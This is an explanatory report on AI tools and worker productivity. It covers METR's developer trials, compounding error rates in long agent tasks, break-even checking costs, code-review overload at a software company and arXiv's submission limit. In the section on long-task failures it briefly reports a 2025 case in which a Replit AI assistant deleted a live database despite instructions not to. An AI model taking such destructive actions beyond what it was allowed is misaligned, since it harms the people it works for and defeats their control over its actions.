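One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the comparison derives its METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the index is a poor guide to the length of tasks a model can complete, the ratios will be wrong. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which Naam can't rule out because Anthropic hasn't published similarly detailed data.

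The objection about impossible tasks could matter a great deal. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or make a hopeless idea work. If a quarter of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time, so there would be no 80% horizon. If a tenth were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would halve the measured horizon under the earlier assumption about odds.

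Benchmark and workplace horizons may also measure human time differently. The people METR times usually have little background in a task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. A task METR counts as two hours might take such an employee much less time. This would make benchmark horizons look longer than workplace ones even if the agent performed equally well on both.

Naam is probably right that there is a gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, and a factor of 33 shouldn't be treated as a measurement of it.

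### Why do long tasks fail, and how can agents recover?

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an AI agent has a task with 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete the task 80% of the time, it could make only about one error in 450 steps.

| Error rate per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Steps at which success is an even chance |
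|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

In this model, halving the error rate per step doubles the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step would therefore double the horizon, even though the improvement would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests because many errors don't ruin the result. A coding agent can run its program, see that a test fails and fix the mistake. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In the METR paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more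 reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

To recover from a mistake, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. A failed test is a clear sign, but a plausible wrong figure in a report may give none. Errors are also seldom independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start can carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing, and it may repeat the misreading when it reviews its own work.

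Some actions can't easily be undone, even if the agent notices its mistake at once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a 2025 case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Actions like this have to be checked before the agent takes them.

People still do part of the correcting. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks count as successes for the agents, but they took some of the researchers' time.

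## When does an AI-assisted task take longer than doing it by hand?

A tool that writes a draft in seconds can still cost its user time. The user has to tell it what to do, wait for the result, check it and sometimes repair it. On average:

Assisted time = instructing and waiting + checking + (chance of failure × repair)

The tool saves time if this total is less than the time the task takes by hand. Setting the two equal gives the failure rate at which the tool stops being worth using:

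Break-even failure rate = (time by hand − instructing and waiting − checking) ÷ repair

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing the tool and waiting for it take 10 minutes. Suppose also that a failed draft is useless, so the user must then spend 60 minutes doing the task by hand.

| Checking time | Total time if the draft is right | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% |
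| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 35 minutes | 45 minutes | 25% |
| 45 minutes | 55 minutes | 8% |
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 0% |

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, getting a draft from an AI tool takes 10, and a failed draft means redoing the task by hand, then a person who can check the draft in 20 minutes breaks even when half the drafts fail. If checking takes 45 minutes, they break even when only one draft in twelve fails. Quicker checking can help more than a more reliable tool. With 45 minutes of checking and a 20% failure rate, the task takes 67 minutes on average. Halving the failure rate reduces that to 61 minutes, which is still longer than doing it by hand, while cutting ten minutes from the check reduces it to 57.

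Repair times vary a great deal. With 45 minutes of checking, the break-even failure rate rises from 8% to 25% if a bad draft takes only 20 minutes to fix, and falls below 6% if the user spends half an hour trying to rescue the draft before starting again. METR (2026) expects repairs to become harder as tools improve, because an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways. Longer repairs would then offset some of the benefit of a lower failure rate.

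Users can also ask the tool to try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, retrying until one works breaks even at the same success rates as redoing a failed task by hand. But a tool may fail at some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with some of METR's. Each retry on such a task adds another round of instructing, waiting and checking, and the user doesn't know that none will work.

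### What did METR's first trial find?

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how long tasks took with AI assistance in a randomised trial for METR. The 16 developers regularly worked on open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had worked on those projects for an average of five years.

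Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

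Tasks took an average of 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The raw averages show an even larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with the equation

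log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results, and three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Still, 16 people is a small group, and the interval runs from almost no slowdown to a very large one.

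To see where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI, and they were idle somewhat more often. For the 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of review and five of waiting. Together these account for less than the 19 extra minutes, and any writing time the AI saved would widen the gap. Prompting and idle time probably made up some of the difference. Testing and debugging may have too, since they were labelled separately from review even when the code came from an AI. The breakdown is rough because it covers only 44 of the tasks with AI.

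Developers checked a lot of AI output that they then didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and every rejected one had already taken some of their time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand.

The trial counted only the time of the developer who did the task, including any changes after a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing. Reviews may also take longer now than they did during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that review times rose after firms adopted AI agents.

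### Why did developers keep using tools that slowed them down?

AI made the developers slower even though they were free to ignore it whenever it wasn't helping. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is part of the explanation. Experience did little to correct their optimism, perhaps because developers did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

The researchers examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. Besides over-optimism, these were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, the AI's low reliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. One developer explained that the AI lacked information about an odd case of backwards compatibility that required a particular line to stay. An expert remembers such things without effort, but has to spend time explaining them to a tool or repairing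 the result.

Nine other causes remain possible. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace because the work was easier. Developers may also have done more on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but the difference could be due to chance, and more code is not always better. The evidence was against six other causes, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. The trial was too small to separate the causes reliably, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

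The developers had a fair idea of which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated how much it would help. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown was largest on the tasks where they expected it to save the least.

### Are developers faster with newer tools?

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents. It published the results in February 2026, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

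| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean tasks took less time with AI. METR (2026) describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

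METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. The trial therefore probably missed many of the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates.

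Leaving a few tasks out of a trial could greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand and 6% less time with AI, while the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 6%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19.

This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with, and their expectations in the first trial were far too optimistic. But a reanalysis of the follow-up data suggests they could at least rank tasks by how much AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI may well have offered a larger speedup on the tasks developers held back than on the ones they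 submitted, but the data can't show how much larger.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Waiting doesn't count toward the task's time if the person can use it fully for other work, but checking does because it needs their attention. If six of the ten minutes in the earlier example are waiting, and the person spends them on other work, the break-even rate with 45 minutes of checking rises from 8% to 18%.

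### How much do newer estimates show?

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. One study (METR, 2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing that estimate by the time each person spent gave time-savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and about one and a half.

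METR treats these speedup factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The language model's time estimates tended to be longer than people's, and the staff's estimates of their speedup were all lower. The method may also miss much of the time spent checking, because it counted a ten-minute window as working time only if the person typed a message in it. Someone who spent half an hour reading the AI's code without typing could add nothing to the total.

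Time savings can also exaggerate the benefit because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The saving looks like nine hours, but if the researcher would never have built it by hand, they have spent an extra hour on a dashboard of uncertain value. In a small sample of the staff's code changes, people said they would not have made nearly half without AI. METR (2026) makes a related criticism of estimates based on chatbot conversations, in which AI appears to cut task time by 80%. AI may save more time on the tasks people bring to a chatbot than on other tasks of the same type.

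METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

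The gap of about 40 points between felt and measured speed in the first trial is a good reason to doubt such answers, but it can't be used to correct other surveys. METR knows of no other study that measured both in the same people, and the trial had 16 developers using tools that are now old. The 2026 survey may also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered it.

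In the most recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is strong evidence that a better model can save a lot of human time on at least one task. Nobody worked without AI, however, so the pilot can't show how either group would have compared with people working by hand.

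### Which minutes does AI save doctors?

Medicine is a useful comparison because hospital software records how long doctors spend on messages and notes. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) studied an early system at UC San Diego Health that drafted replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to the drafts spent about 22% longer reading, probably because they had a draft to read as well as the message. Their replies were about 18% longer, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly.

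AI can save little time on a task that is already short. If a doctor can write a reply in two minutes, an AI draft saves time only if the doctor can read and correct it in less than two minutes. A longer reply may be better for the patient, and editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, but neither benefit saves time.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have a better chance of saving time because notes take longer to write. Doctors can also check much of the note from memory, since they were at the consultation. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at UCLA that assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Compared with the usual method, one scribe cut the time doctors spent in their notes by 9.5%, while the other made no clear difference. That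 time includes corrections made in the note, so the 9.5% already accounts for at least some of the checking, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors missed.

### How many hours do people spend checking?

The vendor surveys from Sonar and Glean suggest that checking and supervising AI takes a lot of working time. This seems at odds with the survey by Kelley and colleagues and the Melbourne study, in which many people said they seldom checked or had skipped checks.

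Both findings could be accurate if a small group does most of the checking. If one user in ten spends 20 hours a week checking and the other nine spend none, the average is two hours a week per user. The surveys also reach different people. A developer whose code goes to paying customers has much more reason to check than someone who asks a chatbot for recipe ideas.

When surveys ask how much time people spend managing AI, the answers may include prompting, waiting and repair as well as checking. In METR's first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, yet review and clean-up took only 9% of their time. At that rate, a developer who used AI for all their work would spend 3.6 hours of a 40-hour week on review and clean-up. The figure may be higher now that agents write much more of the code, but a survey estimate of ten hours of checking a week probably includes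 other work.

Checking may also seem to take longer than it does because it is unpleasant. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to introduce AI. Most of the interviewees accepted the technology itself, but they found checking a strain because they had to understand the AI's work well enough to answer for it. That strain might make checking stand out in people's memories, but the researchers didn't measure how long it took.

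METR's first trial is the best test of these explanations so far, though it covers only part of the question. The developers badly underestimated how long assisted work took them. If people underestimate checking time in the same way, surveys would understate the hours it takes. But vendors that sell checking tools have an interest in high numbers, which could inflate the results. Determining which error is larger would require measured checking times for the same people.

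### Which tasks gain and which lose?

Familiarity with the material is one of the better-supported predictors that a task will take longer with AI. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well. It could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when code changes) for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

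The same tool can slow an expert down and speed a newcomer up. Suppose it takes ten minutes to instruct and fails on half of its attempts, and the user then has to do the task by hand. An expert who needs 30 minutes to do the task by hand and ten to check a draft will take 35 minutes on average with the tool, five more than without it. A newcomer who needs three hours by hand and one hour to check will average 160 minutes, 20 fewer than without it. This assumes that the newcomer can recognise a failed draft. One who can't will seem to save far more time, because the errors are left uncorrected.

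Expertise has a more mixed effect than familiarity. Experts work faster by hand, which leaves less time to save, but they may also check the AI's output faster and write better instructions. An experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language may gain the most, because writing the code by hand would be slow, but their general knowledge of programming still helps them check it.

Whether the same person saves time with the same tool can depend on the quality the task requires. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a standard programming benchmark. If an agent passes the tests 80% of the time, its failure rate is 20% for someone who only needs code that passes, but 60% for someone who must also satisfy the maintainers. In the earlier example, with 20 minutes of checking, the agent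 saves the first person time but makes the task take longer for the second. The second person may lose less time in practice, because adding documentation or tidying the style is quicker than starting again. For some critical tasks that are hard to verify, METR thinks AI needs to succeed at least 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile.

AI is most likely to save time on tasks that have quick, reliable tests. Becker and colleagues contrast their result in METR's trial with an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers wrote a simple web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Developers with AI were 56% faster, even though their model was much weaker than the ones in METR's trial. The task was also small and started from scratch, so the tests were not the only advantage.

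People can sometimes check AI output faster by writing tests themselves. If a test takes two hours to write and cuts the checking time for each later task from 45 minutes to ten, it will have saved more time than it took by the fourth task. Writing a test is therefore worthwhile for a monthly report that repeats the same calculations, but not for a briefing that someone will write only once.

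## What happens when AI output grows faster than the people who can check it?

AI-assisted work takes up other people's time as well as the user's. A developer who writes twice as many code changes sends colleagues twice as many to review, but the colleagues have no more hours in the week. They can let a queue build up, review faster, leave some reviewing to software, or let changes through unread.

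### What happened at a company that doubled its output?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did all of these to some degree. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI coding tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

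Output per developer barely changed when the target was announced, but by the tenth month it had doubled, from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold because more developers were also contributing. The number of code reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
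|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. If the shares in the table apply to the same months as these volumes, reviewers commented on 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100. Human reviewers were therefore doing more work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and silently approved about twice as many as before. A reviewer can read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting, so the figures don't show how many of these reviews were superficial.

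Pull requests that received careful review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company came closer to their earlier level, but only because more of the work skipped careful review.

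Reverts are changes that undo an earlier change, often because it caused a problem. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly even though there was less human review. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI, but 1.4 times as many reverts.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. Developers revert code only after somebody notices a defect, and counting reverts doesn't measure outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. The researchers also didn't measure how many bugs the automated reviewers caught.

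The study is observational, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. They attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The evidence on what caused the changes in review is even weaker, because those figures are only company-wide trends.

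Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity, since they leave out design, meetings and mentoring. A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so that doesn't seem to have happened here, although AI may use more lines to do the same job. The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, and the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on reviewers may be more typical, since Chen and Stratton found longer reviews at other firms too.

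### How much can a fixed number of people check?

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes the problem with a simple model. Machines check a share *m* of the output, however much there is, for example by running automatic tests. People check as much of the rest as they have time for:

Share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

Here *h* is the time people have for checking divided by the time they would need to check everything the machines leave for them, up to a maximum of 1. When *h* is 1, all the output gets checked.

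Suppose machines check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest. Together they check 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles and people have no extra time, they can check only a quarter of the rest (*h* = 0.25), and the total share checked falls to 40%. The table continues the example, starting from 100 outputs.

| Outputs | Checked by machines | Checked by people | Share checked | Unchecked |
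|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 40 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 120 |
| 400 | 80 | 40 | 30% | 280 |
| 800 | 160 | 40 | 25% | 600 |

When output doubles from 100 to 200, the number of checked outputs rises from 60 to 80, but the number of unchecked ones triples from 40 to 120. To check 60% of output again, the organisation would have to double either the hours people spend checking or the share of output that machines check. If machines could check everything, growth in output would cause no shortage of checking. The shortage is therefore likely to be worst in work where only a person can judge the result.

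The model fits the software company's figures well if only reviews with written comments count as human checks. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before and 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer had commented on as many pull requests as before, the share with comments would have fallen from 39% to 19%. It fell to 21%. The same calculation for all human reviews gives a fall from 89% to 43%, but the share fell only to 68%. Reviewers made up the difference by approving more pull requests without comment.

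That difference points to something the model leaves out, the quality of the checks. Of the terms in the earlier formula for escaped errors, the model covers only *c*, the share of output that someone checks. A reviewer under pressure can keep *c* high by reading faster, but will then catch a smaller share of the errors. Gan notes that the model also omits the error rate of unchecked output, whether people check the riskiest items first, and whether an institution records the problems that people find, so a rise in recorded errors wouldn't by itself prove that checkers were overloaded.

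Even when an institution recruits checkers as fast as output grows, each item may get less scrutiny than before. Gan found that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers have become less confident in their own judgments. Longer reviews aren't always better, and Gan doesn't show that AI caused either change.

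### Why did releases rise so much less than code?

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing software to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the output added by AI tools gets through every step. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

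| Measure of output | Multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work on their own affected releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

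Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. Extra code is of little use if nobody has time to review it, combine it with the rest of the program and prepare a release. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if a stage needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and below one, even an unlimited supply of one input can raise output only so far. The researchers' estimate is 0.25. If *G* is the factor by which output grew at one stage, growth at the next stage is:

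Next *G* = (0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula, applied once for each of the five later stages, predicts 9% more releases, and the measured increase was 10%. With unlimited code and the same human effort, it still predicts only about 9% more releases, so a tool that wrote code even faster would make almost no difference.

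Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, about twice the maximum the formula predicts, however much code is added. Demirer and colleagues suggest that these agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If so, the gap between code and releases could narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

The close fit for autocomplete is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the model's two parameters to match the same results. The model also doesn't show which human step holds up the work. It could be review, but also design, testing or deciding what to build. The number of releases may be a poor measure of progress too, since a team that publishes a new version every month will probably keep doing so however much new code each version contains.

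The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the researchers also found that the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store.

The weak-link account can explain this if developers now publish apps faster than they can test and polish them. Limited demand could also explain it. People have only so much time for apps, and search results have only so many places near the top, so even good new apps may compete for the same users. Easier development may also have attracted weaker projects that nobody would have finished before. Or users may need more time to find the new apps, since the study has barely a year of data on agents. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The distinction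 matters because hiring more testers would help if the apps are unpolished, but would do little if users have no time for them.

Over the same period, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that most of the added apps reach hardly anyone. That is probably right, but the number of successful apps can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings.

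Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to shrink development teams and put more resources into later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would help with a shortage of reviewers, although the people with time to spare may not be good reviewers.

### Who gets the extra checking?

Office workers sometimes use the word "workslop" for AI output they receive that nobody has checked. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* defines it as content that seems professional but is of uncertain quality. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US employees by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents judged for themselves what counted, and one example was enough to put someone in the 40%. The survey therefore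 shows that receiving workslop is common, but it doesn't measure what share of office work is workslop.

Tate and Yang describe work shifting from the people who draft documents to the experts who review them. The author of a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but now the proportions are reversed. An author with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Some reviewers who can't keep up "let it go". These claims come from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

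The proportions can also reverse without reviewers spending longer on each report. Suppose a report used to take its author eight hours and its reviewer two. If AI cuts the author's time to half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. Reviewers are worse off only if drafts become harder to correct or more of them arrive. Both seem likely when authors don't know the subject and can produce several reports in a day.

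Programmers face a similar problem with colleagues' code. Engineers can end up helping co-workers whose AI-generated programs are incomplete, University of California, Berkeley, researchers noted, according to Scientific American. An engineer can at least ask a co-worker to do better next time, but maintainers of open-source software, which is free and open to contributions from anyone, often deal with strangers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because they had received so many AI-written reports of nonexistent security flaws. A maintainer may need hours to disprove a report that takes seconds to generate.

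*The Final Bottleneck* (2026), an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes what happens when contributions arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. If a project receives 30 a day and its maintainers can review 25, the backlog reaches 2,500 after 500 days, and a new contribution then has to wait 100 days. By then the rest of the program may have changed so much that nobody can merge it, and its author may have lost interest. Ronacher argues that projects in this position have to restrict incoming contributions. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers' time but shuts out newcomers whose work is good.

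#### Did arXiv's limit on submissions work?

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, faced the same choice on a larger scale. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers. In the past, people could write papers only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few who greatly exceeded the normal rate. AI has removed that natural limit.

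arXiv first tried to make authors do more of the checking. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risked a one-year suspension. On 1 October, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit therefore had no obvious effect on the total in its first month, though submissions might have risen even more without it. The limit also leaves a lot of room for growth, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match October's total. The science blogger telescoper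 (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit itself, arguing that the amount of science on arXiv should depend on how much science people are doing, not on how much time volunteers have for moderation. Researchers who use AI carefully may have good reasons to post more than two papers a month, and even rejected papers count toward the limit. The objection is strong because the rule treats careful and careless authors alike. But arXiv would have to examine the papers to tell them apart, and it is short of people to do so. Without any limit, moderators would have to spend less time on each paper or leave authors waiting longer, and readers would have to do more of the checking.

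### What is verification debt?

People who run out of time to check AI output may use it anyway and plan to check it later. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for the validation still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt begins when someone carries an unchecked result into a later claim or decision. A researcher can collect fifty unchecked ideas from a chatbot without creating any debt, as long as they remain clearly provisional, but the debt starts to grow once the researcher bases an experiment on one of them.

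A result with verification debt may be correct, but nobody knows whether it is, and finding out gets harder as more work depends on it. People forget where a figure came from, or whether a person or an AI suggested an assumption. They may also come to believe a claim just because they have seen it often.

Putting off a check can still be sensible. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to check a figure that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each document that uses a wrong figure takes an hour to correct. Leaving the figure unchecked adds an average of three minutes of correction per document. If the figure appears in only one or two documents, skipping the check saves time, but if it appears in seven or more, checking first takes less time. This assumes that any error eventually comes to light and does no other harm. If either assumption is false, there is reason to check earlier.

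Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that research would stop if scientists tried to verify everything. They propose "decision gates", points where researchers must check the claims that the next step depends on, or a named person must explicitly accept the remaining debt. They also suggest keeping a map of which claims depend on which, so that when researchers find a mistake, they can correct everything that relied on it. Their article is a commentary and doesn't test whether the system saves more time than it takes. AI agents could draw up much of the map, but people would still have to check it.

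The backlog of unchecked AI output can become large in mathematics. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a month after its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. Computers can reduce the backlog more in mathematics than in most fields because they can check formal proofs. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve and work out what the proof adds to their understanding.

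### What happens when expert reviewers leave?

Reviewing often depends on a few people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a small number of reviewers handled far more pull requests than the rest. If ten reviewers each handle 20 pull requests a week and two of them leave, the other eight must each handle 25, which gives them more reason to leave too.

Tate and Yang found burnout and high turnover among the subject experts in the organisations they spoke with. They write that when an expert resigns, a more junior colleague may take over, trust AI-generated content more readily and approve it quickly. In Gan's model this would look like an improvement, because people who spend less time on each item can check a larger share of the output. A manager who tracked only the number of approvals might see the backlog shrink and conclude that the problem was solved, even as more errors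 got through.

In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) expects the division of labour in software teams to change even if nobody leaves. Junior developers may write less code and become the first to check AI output, while senior engineers spend more time reviewing how the parts of a system fit together. That would make senior engineers harder to replace. The argument is better read as an informed guess than as a finding, because it rests on eight sources, seven of which are blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners.

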